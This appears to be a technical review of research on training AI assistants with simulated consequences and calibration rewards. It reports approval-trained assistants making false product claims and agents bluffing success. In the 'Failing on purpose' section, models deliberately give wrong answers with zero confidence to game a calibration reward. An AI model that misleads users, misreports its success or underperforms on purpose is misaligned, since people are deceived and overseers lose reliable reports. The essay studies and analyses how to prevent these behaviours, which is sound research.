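At the end of a conversation, let s stand for the facts, such as which features each product really has. Let z stand for the shopper's state of mind, including what the shopper now believes. EU(s, z) is the expected benefit to this shopper from everything they go on to do, if the facts are s. Later benefits count for less, since each step of delay multiplies a benefit by γ, a number below 1. Liang and colleagues then define two values for the conversation:

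foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the shopper assigns to s, and P(s | w) is the probability a world model assigns to s based on its own information w. The formulas differ only in which of these probabilities they use. Someone who rates the assistant right after talking to it can base the rating only on the foresight value.

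The assistant's words affect z, which changes the probabilities in the foresight value, so an assistant can raise that value by making the shopper too hopeful. The assistant's words affect the hindsight value only by changing what the shopper does.

Suppose a television's listing doesn't give the resolution, and the world model estimates a 40 percent chance that the set is 8K. A purchase scores 1 if the set is 8K and −1 if it isn't. If the assistant claims that it is 8K, the shopper becomes 95 percent sure and buys it. The claim has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 but a hindsight value of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. If the assistant admits that the listing doesn't give the resolution, the shopper leaves without buying, which scores 0 on both measures. The unsupported claim therefore rates higher than the admission only under foresight.

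This works only if the assistant's claims can't directly influence the simulated outcome. The simulator is a language model, and if it reads a conversation in which the assistant says a television is 8K, it may well describe an 8K television arriving, even if that is false. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that it affects the outcome only through the shopper's choice. Their central claim is that the simulator can then be inaccurate without giving the assistant an incentive to mislead, because nothing the assistant says can change the simulator's mistakes.

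The claim is correct about attempts to influence the simulator, but the assistant can still learn to repeat the simulator's mistakes. If the world model put the chance of 8K at 70 percent when the true chance was 40 percent, the bluff would score 0.40 and training would favor it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) found that such errors can also grow as the policy changes during training while the world model stays fixed.

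### What the theorem assumes

The theorem in the appendix of *RLHS* is about how far ahead an evaluator needs to see. It assumes that the evaluator compares two histories that start from the same information, and sees N steps of each beyond the conversation. It also assumes that the benefit at each step lies between a fixed minimum and maximum, and that the evaluator chooses by the rule that preference training usually assumes, with total benefit in place of reward. A factor β in this rule sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better history. The first version by Liang and colleagues also stated that the evaluator judges all past benefits accurately, and that the AI's output does not change how the world responds to the person's actions.

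Under these assumptions, the benefits that the evaluator doesn't see can change the comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

As N grows, this limit shrinks toward zero, and the evaluator's choices approach those of someone who could see the whole future. With benefits between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. A limit of 6.3 is useless for judging a purchase worth at most 1, so the theorem guarantees little about short simulations unless nothing important happens after they end.

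The shopping task is designed so that no consequences come after the simulation ends. In other settings, a short simulation can miss later harm, as with the transplant patient in Williams and colleagues' experiment who skipped a dose and reported feeling wonderful. Some harms also come from repeated use rather than from any one decision. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people over repeated conversations with AI about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The effect in its title developed over time, so a simulation that ended with the user's next decision would miss it.

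The proof bounds only the benefits that the evaluator doesn't see. It doesn't cover errors in the simulator, and the claim about incentives rests on the definitions rather than the theorem.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues built three tasks in which an assistant advises a customer on goods such as televisions, on restaurants, or on online courses. Each task has ten categories, and each scenario offers three options from one category. An option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution, a Mexican restaurant's vegan dishes, or a course's certificate. Each feature is present, absent or unspecified, so each category has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions. As before, only the assistant sees the features, though the customer sometimes sees the prices. The customer must have a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios also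 wants the cheapest option that has it.

One language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged the assistants. It talked to the assistants of two stores, chose an option or nothing at each, and then picked the store whose service it preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons per task to train copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and tested the trained copies on 1,200 other scenarios.

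The customer got either partial or oracle hindsight. With partial hindsight, they learned only how their own choice turned out, much as a real buyer would. With oracle hindsight, they received the full set of information.

True utility is the same purchase score as before, with 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. If two suitable televisions cost $900 and $1,200, buying the more expensive one scores 900 / 1,200 = 0.75. The measure penalizes an unmet requirement much more than a high price. An assistant that leads every shopper to buy the $1,200 set gets the same average score as one that leads seven in eight to buy the $900 set and the eighth to buy an unsuitable one.

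The results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task cover two training methods, DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO generates new replies during training and adjusts the model according to a reward model's scores. Satisfaction scores here range from −1 to 1.

| Training | Source of simulated outcomes | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
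| DPO, partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Shoppers who consulted the approval-trained assistants ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO when the feedback was immediate, which fits the idea that optimizing harder for a faulty reward makes its faults worse. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while training on hindsight ratings raised utility.

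The last row is the best evidence that the simulator doesn't have to be very good. There, the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes, and about 93 percent of the improvement remained. But the task was easy, since it mainly required judging correctly whether one product met one requirement.

A utility of 0.18 is still low. If the three versions of each feature are equally likely, about 70 percent of scenarios contain an option listed as having the required feature. An assistant that read the table correctly and named the cheapest such option would then average a utility of about 0.7.

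### The human study

Liang and colleagues also tested the shopping assistants on 200 people in the United States. In each of ten scenarios drawn at random from the test set, ten participants used a copy of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and ten used a copy trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement and could ask about the feature, ask about the price, or make a decision. The models had generated all the replies in advance.

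Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, while non-buyers got no new information, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the item, and these choices were used to calculate the regret rate.

| Measure | Approval training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
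| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought, but the hindsight-trained assistant led to much better purchases. Satisfaction with it was also a better guide to the quality of its advice. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant (p = 0.0005) but not significantly for the approval-trained one (p = 0.47). With about 100 participants, the first p-value implies a modest correlation of roughly 0.34. These results come close to showing that training on consequences makes a model less persuasive when it is wrong.

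Participants all saw prewritten replies from the same ten scenarios, so the study is stronger evidence about how people respond to those replies than about how the models would behave in new scenarios. The tiny p-values for the main differences (4 × 10⁻⁸ for true utility) make the evidence look broader than it is. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained model was consistently ahead across the ten scenarios, so the direction of the effect is probably reliable.

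The study had no group using the model from before either kind of training, so the gap of 0.59 in utility combines the harm from approval training with any benefit from hindsight training. Both probably contributed, because utility in the simulations fell during approval training and rose during hindsight training.

Because the replies were prewritten, participants also couldn't argue with the assistant, so the study doesn't test whether it would give in when a customer insisted that a 4K television was really 8K. Participants didn't spend their own money, and the typical participant finished in about five minutes. The models were also small and are now old. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes reading the table, but it might also be better at finding misleading statements that go unnoticed even in hindsight.

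In a separate check, thirty participants visited both stores in each of ten scenarios and voted on which they preferred. The simulated judge agreed with the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, since a judge that agreed only 75 percent of the time would still match all ten about once in eighteen tests. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) gives some reason for caution, citing several studies in which simulated users were too cooperative or knew more than real people would. A simulated shopper who is too trusting would make immediate ratings look more harmful than they are, while one who already knows which televisions have 8K would make them look less harmful.

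### Transfer to other tests

Liang and colleagues also gave the shopping-trained models three general benchmarks, without further training. On TruthfulQA, where a model chooses between a true answer and a common falsehood, hindsight training gave higher accuracy than approval training. HaluEval asks whether a given reply contains made-up information, and TrustLLM tests several aspects of trustworthiness. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

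| Test | Before training | Approval training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval accuracy, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval accuracy, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval accuracy, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM hallucination, average accuracy | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM refusals to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

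The sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change. Hindsight training lowered the score only from 0.685 to 0.667, so the model still adjusted its answers to please users almost as much as before. Liang and colleagues give no margin of error for the change.

One would expect this from the tasks, because the shoppers had a requirement but never stated a mistaken opinion that the assistant could agree with. Training encouraged the assistant to describe products accurately but did little to encourage it to contradict anyone.

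The other gains are larger but uneven. On HaluEval, hindsight training beat the untrained model by only 1 to 4 points, and much of its lead over approval training arose because approval training made the model worse. The biggest improvement over the untrained model on the hallucination tests was in TrustLLM's question answering, from 0.41 to 0.52. The model may have refused more privacy requests because it judged private data better or because it had learned to hold back in general. It might have learned to hold back from shoppers doing better when it admitted that a feature was unspecified.

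Liang and colleagues don't report a Brier score or expected calibration error. Their hindsight-trained assistant sometimes acknowledged that it lacked information. In one example, a shopper wanted a television that plays 3D movies, and the listing for the cheapest of three sets didn't specify whether it could. The approval-trained model told the shopper that all three could. The hindsight-trained model told the shopper that the feature was unspecified for the cheapest set and recommended the cheaper of the other two. Good calibration should produce this kind of behavior, but a few examples can't show how often the model was right when it sounded sure.

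### Consequences or better information?

In all three tasks, the simulated outcome mostly reveals information already in the table. A shopper who unpacks the television learns that it has only 4K, but a shopper who saw the table would have known that without buying it. The experiment compares evaluators who know neither the facts nor the outcome with evaluators who learn both. No group sees the table right after the conversation without also learning the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether the consequence itself adds anything.

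Some of the experiment's details suggest that the second rating differs from the first mostly because the shopper has more information. The instructions for rating satisfaction reserve the lowest score for assistants that are misleading, irrelevant or frustrating, and the highest for those that are clear, accurate and helpful. A shopper who can't see the table has trouble judging accuracy, but can do it easily after learning that the television lacks 8K, so the second rating is partly a fact-check.

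Liang and colleagues say they study evaluators who wrongly predict what will happen later, whereas earlier work studied evaluators who can't see everything that an AI does. These problems are different in principle, since a person could know everything about a used car today and still misjudge when it will break down. But the shoppers mispredict their satisfaction only because they can't see the table, so the experiment doesn't separate the two problems.

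Another, more general reason to think of hindsight simulation as a way of informing evaluators is that a simulated outcome can't contain information the simulator lacks. If the simulator has the information that a medicine is dangerous, someone could tell the evaluator directly. Without that information, the simulated patient will be fine. Real outcomes, by contrast, can reveal things that nobody knew beforehand.

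A simulated outcome may still inform people better than a table or a document. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong answers even though they had the source text, because finding the relevant passage took time. An outcome draws attention to what mattered for the decision. It also exposes paltering, the true but misleading statements that hurt shoppers most in *Machine Bullshit*.

However, customers can't always discover from an outcome what was wrong with the advice. In one failure case from *RLHS*, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. Option C cost $584, but its listing didn't include this information. The approval-trained assistant claimed that C had adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that A was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it.

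The purchase scores 770 / 950 = 0.81, but the customer never learns about option B and so has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, although the statement that only A qualified was false. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge decisions partly by comparing them with what other choices would have led to. With partial hindsight, the customer can't make this comparison.

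The same gap could reward excessive pessimism. If the assistant wrongly says that nothing meets the requirement, the customer leaves and never discovers the mistake. Partial hindsight should therefore be better at discouraging false promises than this kind of error. Oracle hindsight would catch both, but it gives the evaluator further information that real customers rarely have.

Most of the measured gain therefore probably comes from better-informed evaluators. Simulating consequences might add more when the evaluator knows the facts but prefers a pleasing answer. For example, the chef in Williams and colleagues' experiment, who wanted permission to take heroin, might give a different rating after a simulated relapse. The *RLHS* tasks include no such user, because every shopper wants the required feature.

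### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A reply can also have consequences within the conversation, by making the user's task easier or harder to finish. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded each reply by simulating several possible continuations and scoring the whole conversations. The reward is

average over continuations of [task score − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement score]

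The task score compares the final product with a reference, for instance by running a finished program on tests. The second term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A language model assigns the engagement score, from 0 to 1, by judging how interactive the conversation was. The reward therefore mixes outcome reward with approval.

Suppose a user makes a vague request. If the assistant answers immediately, the final product succeeds 40 percent of the time. If it asks a question first, the success rate is 80 percent, but the extra turn adds 0.1 to the length penalty. A judge who scores only the assistant's first reply gives the question no credit for solving the task. If the rest of the conversation is simulated before scoring, the question scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the immediate answer scores 0.4, all else being equal.

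In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote one that also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The simulated user objected, but the final program was still wrong. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences, and its program passed every test. A judge of helpfulness shown only the first replies preferred the immediate program. Simulating further turns reversed the preference, and two turns gave a good balance between benefit and the computation required.

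Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. With the online version of DPO, the pass rate for programs rose from 9.3 to 13.0 percent, and accuracy on hard math problems rose from 11.0 to 16.5 percent. They then had 201 people write documents with different assistants. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent. One user of the untrained model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

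A model can act on its uncertainty by asking a question. On a separate test of ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent, but also on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. It had learned both to ask more often in general and to tell the two kinds apart. The study doesn't measure false claims or caving, so the complaint about agreement is only a hint that the method reduces sycophancy.

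### More realistic simulated users

The gains from such training depend on how the user is simulated. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same judges and learning algorithm, and changed only the simulated user. In one condition, the simulator was a language model told to act like a user, as in *CollabLLM*. In another, they first trained the simulator on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

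They then had 283 people write documents while comparing two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the untrained one in 50.6 percent of comparisons, which is not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1 percent.

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator had seemed much better than this when tested with that simulator, where its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale. With the realistic simulator, it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with the realistic one. Using a larger model to play the user didn't significantly help, but enlarging the simulator trained on real messages did.

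These results don't directly contradict the human study in *CollabLLM*. Suh and colleagues based rewards on judges' opinions of whole conversations, while *CollabLLM* also checked the finished work against a reference. This difference may explain why role-playing users were enough for *CollabLLM* but not for Suh and colleagues. The realistic simulator had little effect on numerical accuracy or the correctness of code. It mainly improved how the assistant engaged with people, which is useful but different from making it more truthful.

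The shopper in *RLHS* was also a role-playing model, yet the benefits carried over to people. One likely reason is that participants in the human study had little room to behave unexpectedly, since they could only ask about a feature or a price, or make a decision. In open conversation, people ramble, misunderstand and lose patience, so a simulator has to reproduce a much wider range of behavior accurately.

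In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained with simulated users to ask questions learned some strategies that also worked with people. But participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, and the simulation's simple model of impatience didn't capture this. The paper suggests that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. Future simulated users could imitate this by tracking which important facts they haven't yet mentioned.

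*MIMESIS* (2026) also uses a learned user simulator, and keeps it fixed while the assistant trains. It rewards the assistant for completing the task, and also turns the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The notes guide the assistant only during training, and it must still reply from the visible conversation alone. Like hindsight feedback, this gives the trainer information that the assistant lacked when it replied. But a user's private reaction is still an opinion, so a user who believes a false promise will produce a misleading note.

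*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to anticipate the user's response and revise its reply accordingly. The reward is task performance minus a penalty for the number of turns and message length. Predicting a user's reaction would be just as useful for flattery, so the effect on honesty depends on whether the assistant can raise its task score by pleasing the user without doing better work.

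## Scoring stated confidence against what happened

The shopping assistants trained on hindsight ratings never had to say how sure they were, so nobody knows how well calibrated they became. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, rewarding results usually made agents better at their tasks, but their stated confidence became reliably more accurate only when the reward also scored it. Acting in an environment was mostly not enough to calibrate them, even though an agent that keeps failing has plenty of evidence that it fails.

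### Four attempts at one task

Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, trained agents to answer questions from a database. The agent writes an SQL query, runs it, and sees the resulting rows or error message. It then states whether it thinks its answer is right. In the longer version of the task, it can try again, up to six turns in total. At the end, a program checks the answer and assigns a reward of 1 or 0, which the agent doesn't see.

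The training algorithm is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of everything in that attempt, including the closing statement about whether it worked. Suppose the agent makes four attempts:

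| Result | Agent's statement | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with 0.1 bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | "Right" | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Success | "Wrong" | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Failure | "Wrong" | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Failure | "Right" | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.09 |

When training rewards only the outcome, a failed attempt that admits failure gets the same penalty as one that claims success. Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the model's statement about whether it succeeded matches the result. The bonus needs no extra labeling, because the trainer already has both the statement and the result.

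An honest failure still gets a negative advantage in this group, but a smaller one than the bluff. The bonus has more effect when all the attempts end the same way. If all four fail, outcome reward gives every attempt 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. If two of the four admit failure, the bonus makes the rewards 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Dividing by their standard deviation of 0.05 turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, so on tasks the agent always fails, the small bonus trains it to admit failure as strongly as a bonus of 1 would.

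Outcome reward leaves an agent's admissions of failure free to drift, at least when they come last and can't affect the result. This is a weaker claim than Zhu's, which is that outcome reward actively trains agents to suppress honest admissions. Suppose that after failing, an agent admits it 30 percent of the time. Training makes whatever the agent said less likely, so each admission lowers the log-odds of admitting in proportion to 0.7, and each bluff raises them in proportion to 0.3. Because 30 percent of the statements are admissions and 70 percent are bluffs, the two effects cancel on average (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.3). The results from the six-turn task fit this, since two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder changed in opposite directions. Under outcome reward, the share of answers flagged as wrong that were actually right fell from 54.3 to 44.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version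 and rose from 18.7 to 36.5 percent for the 3-billion-parameter version.

The bonus changed that figure dramatically. These are the 7B results, averaged over five benchmarks:

| Measure | Untrained | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 68.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |
| Of answers flagged wrong, share that were right | 54.3% | 44.4% | 7.7% |
| Of answers declared right, share that were wrong | 25.0% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

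The last row matters most for honesty because it counts confident errors, and it barely changed. Zhu's other totals suggest this is because the bonus-trained agent mainly learned to stop flagging correct answers. They imply that it flagged only about 1.6 percent of its answers, although 23.5 percent were wrong. It flagged roughly 6 percent of its mistakes, compared with about 15 percent for the agent trained on outcomes alone.

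A yes-or-no bonus encourages this. An agent that is 60 percent sure of its answer earns an average bonus of 0.06 by declaring it right and 0.04 by flagging it, so an agent that succeeds three times in four will seldom have reason to flag anything. The results were somewhat better when the 3B model had only one try. The share of its flags that were correct rose from 76.3 percent to at least 98.7 percent, and the share of its mistakes that it flagged rose from 26.3 percent to as much as 30.2 percent.

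Zhu applied the bonus only during the first two-thirds of training, because a larger, permanent one reduced accuracy somewhat. Calibration also helped when Zhu continued training the 3B agents with their own verdicts as the reward. The agent trained on outcomes alone soon approved nearly everything it did, and its accuracy rose by 0.5 points. The bonus-trained agent remained more critical of its own work and gained 2.8 points.

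### Why the Brier reward is highest at the true probability

An agent that can state a probability doesn't have to round 60 percent up to "right". Let p be the chance of success given what the agent has seen, and c the chance it states. The Brier reward is 1 − (c − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Success brings 1 − (1 − c)² and happens with probability p, while failure brings 1 − c² and happens with probability 1 − p. The average reward is therefore

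p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the agent states. It is zero when c equals p and negative otherwise, so the agent does best by stating the true probability. Overstating or understating by 20 points lowers the score by 0.04 on average. The trainer doesn't need to know p, since scoring each attempt on its outcome gives this average over many attempts.

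The square is essential. If the reward were 1 − |c − outcome|, its average would be 1 − p + c(2p − 1), a straight line in c. The best statement would then be 100 percent whenever p is above one half and 0 percent whenever it is below, as with the yes-or-no bonus. Statisticians call a rule "strictly proper" if, like the Brier score, it has its best average only when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

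### Predicting success during an episode

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied this reward to agents in three text environments: household chores in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld, and shopping in WebShop, a simulated online store. At every step, a Qwen2.5-7B agent chose an action and stated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the episode would end in success. Hathidara scored each number against how the episode ended rather than whether the step was correct, because many different routes lead to success.

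The first round of training used recordings of the untrained agent. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. Hathidara also compared rewards on WebShop, where six ways of scoring confidence gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, while the task reward alone gave 0.559.

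That comparison is weaker evidence against outcome reward than it looks. In the recordings, the model received the task reward for repeating the recorded action, whether or not the episode succeeded. Only 56 percent of the outputs from the version without a confidence score contained a readable number, and the evaluation counted the rest as 50 percent, which pulls AUROC toward 0.5. The test recordings contained only about twenty successes. The near-tie among the six rewards also doesn't show that they calibrate equally well, because AUROC depends only on the order of the stated numbers. One of the six, the absolute difference, favors extreme answers.

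Live training on ALFWorld was a better test because the control agent was rewarded for finishing its chores and for stating its confidence in a readable format. The other four versions were also rewarded for accurate confidence.

| Measure | Untrained | Outcome and format | Outcome, format and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes completed | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
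| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

Rewarding outcomes did not improve calibration, while scoring confidence lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12. But none of the agents got better at chores, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to the confidence of an agent that learns a lot from its outcomes.

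The fall in ECE also makes the improvement look larger than it was. Failed episodes run longer than successful ones, so only 5.7 percent of all steps came from successful episodes. An agent that stated 5.7 percent confidence at every step would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, and the four trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054. They had mostly learned that they usually fail, which is still useful because the untrained agent's stated confidence averaged 48 percent.

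Episode length distorts AUROC in the same way. A formula that used only the step number, predicting failure more strongly as the episode went on, reached 0.817 over whole episodes, while none of the trained agents reached 0.80. But over the first three steps, the step number gives an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, so the rise to between 0.74 and 0.79 is a real improvement in predicting failure early.

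Trained agents were better at predicting which chores they would fail, even at the first step, before the environment had responded. But Hathidara found no detectable improvement when comparing successful and failed attempts at the same chore. Such an agent can warn a user that it tends to fail at this kind of chore, but not that the current attempt has gone wrong. On TextWorld there was some early sign that agents could recognize a failing attempt, though a control run did not establish that the confidence reward had caused this.

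Each live version was trained only once, so some of the differences between the four versions may be due to chance. A 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, a change small enough to be noise. Live training on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent completed fewer than 2 percent of its purchases.

### What search and code do to confidence

An environment also affects confidence through what it sends back. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one that had instructions for using a tool, and one that reinforcement learning had trained to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for math problems. To keep differences in accuracy out of the comparison, they looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong. The figures are average stated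 confidence in those wrong answers:

| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool provides. Faulty code often crashes, so the agent can clearly see that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like supporting evidence. The agent may also become more confident just because it searched.

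This is plausible, but the two tools were never tested on the same questions. Confidence in wrong math answers started at 97 percent and could hardly go up. The two agents were also trained with different recipes. Even with code, the agent was still very badly calibrated, with 87 percent confidence in wrong answers. At most, the result suggests that clear failure reports from an environment temper a model's confidence, and that looking things up can make a model more convincing when it is wrong.

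Training on correctness has a similar problem. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with a reward for right answers only. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to its own output, and counted only the gaps where confidence exceeded accuracy. This overconfidence measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that the reward caused the increase, because it is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single route to a right answer.

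The model's stated confidence changed differently. By the same measure, its overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363 because accuracy rose from 46.4 to 57.4 percent, not because the model stated lower confidence. Correctness training gave users fewer wrong answers, but it also lowered the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.609 to 0.532, so the stated confidence barely helped users tell which answers were wrong.

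### The same reward without an environment

If scoring the statement is what matters, it should work on ordinary questions with an answer key, where nothing the model does has any consequence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method they call RLCR. The model reasons, answers, analyzes its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

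where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90 percent confidence earns −0.81.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

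| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The middle row matches the math results. Correctness training narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy where it raised accuracy, but the gap grew where it didn't. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the gap on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate math experiment, ECE was 0.10 with the term and 0.26 without it.

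The instruction to think about uncertainty improved calibration only slightly by itself. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 when Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model trained only on correctness. ECE was still only 0.09 when they removed the uncertainty analysis from the RLCR model.

So calibration doesn't require an environment. An environment supplies outcomes for claims that have no answer key, such as whether a chore will get done or a customer will be satisfied, but training still has to score the claims against those outcomes. The remaining error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions suggests that calibration learned in one setting only partly carries over to another, which is a reason to train on outcomes from the kinds of situations where people will use the model. None of these experiments included a user who pushed back, so they don't show whether a model that states honest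 odds will stick to them under pressure.

### Failing on purpose

A model can cheat a calibration reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which is then accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do this. When the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-3B only for its Brier score, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets.

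Adding a reward for correctness can prevent deliberate failure, depending on the weights. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly and states p as its confidence, its Brier penalty averages p(1 − p). Under RLCR, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never below the 0 it would get by failing deliberately. If the Brier term counts double, the average is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30 percent chance would then average −0.12 by trying and 0 by failing deliberately.

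Tan and colleagues saw this pattern on a version of HotpotQA with some of the sources removed. Training on correctness alone gave 63 percent accuracy on easy questions and 21 percent on hard ones, but doubling the Brier term lowered these to 53 and 10 percent. The same reward reduced accuracy to zero on one math dataset and did almost no harm on another. In some runs the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That answer doesn't mislead anyone, but a best guess marked "30 percent" would be more useful.

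They also worked out that any strictly proper rule is safe if a right answer given with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one given with zero confidence. RLCR just meets this condition, because both earn exactly 0. In their experiments, models trained with RLCR were about as accurate as models trained on correctness alone.

Xuan and colleagues got much worse results when they used the same formula to train a 3B search agent. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3 percent, compared with 43.1 percent for the agent trained without the formula. They attribute the drop to the tie at zero. Their replacement gives at least 1 for any right answer, plus a bonus for justified confidence, and never more than 0 for a wrong one. The agent trained with it reached 45.5 percent accuracy, but its ECE was 0.303, compared with 0.091 under RLCR and 0.528 without any calibration reward.

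The two findings may be compatible. Under RLCR, giving up is never the best choice, but trying hard questions earns very little reward. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.05 to the average reward for correctness, but only 0.0075 (0.1² − 0.05²) to the average reward under RLCR. With both of its weights set to 1, the replacement formula gives an honest model an average reward of p + p², where p is the chance of success, so the same improvement adds 0.0575. In a noisy training run, a model could easily fail to learn from an incentive as small as RLCR's. Search agents that fail most of their questions would be the most affected.

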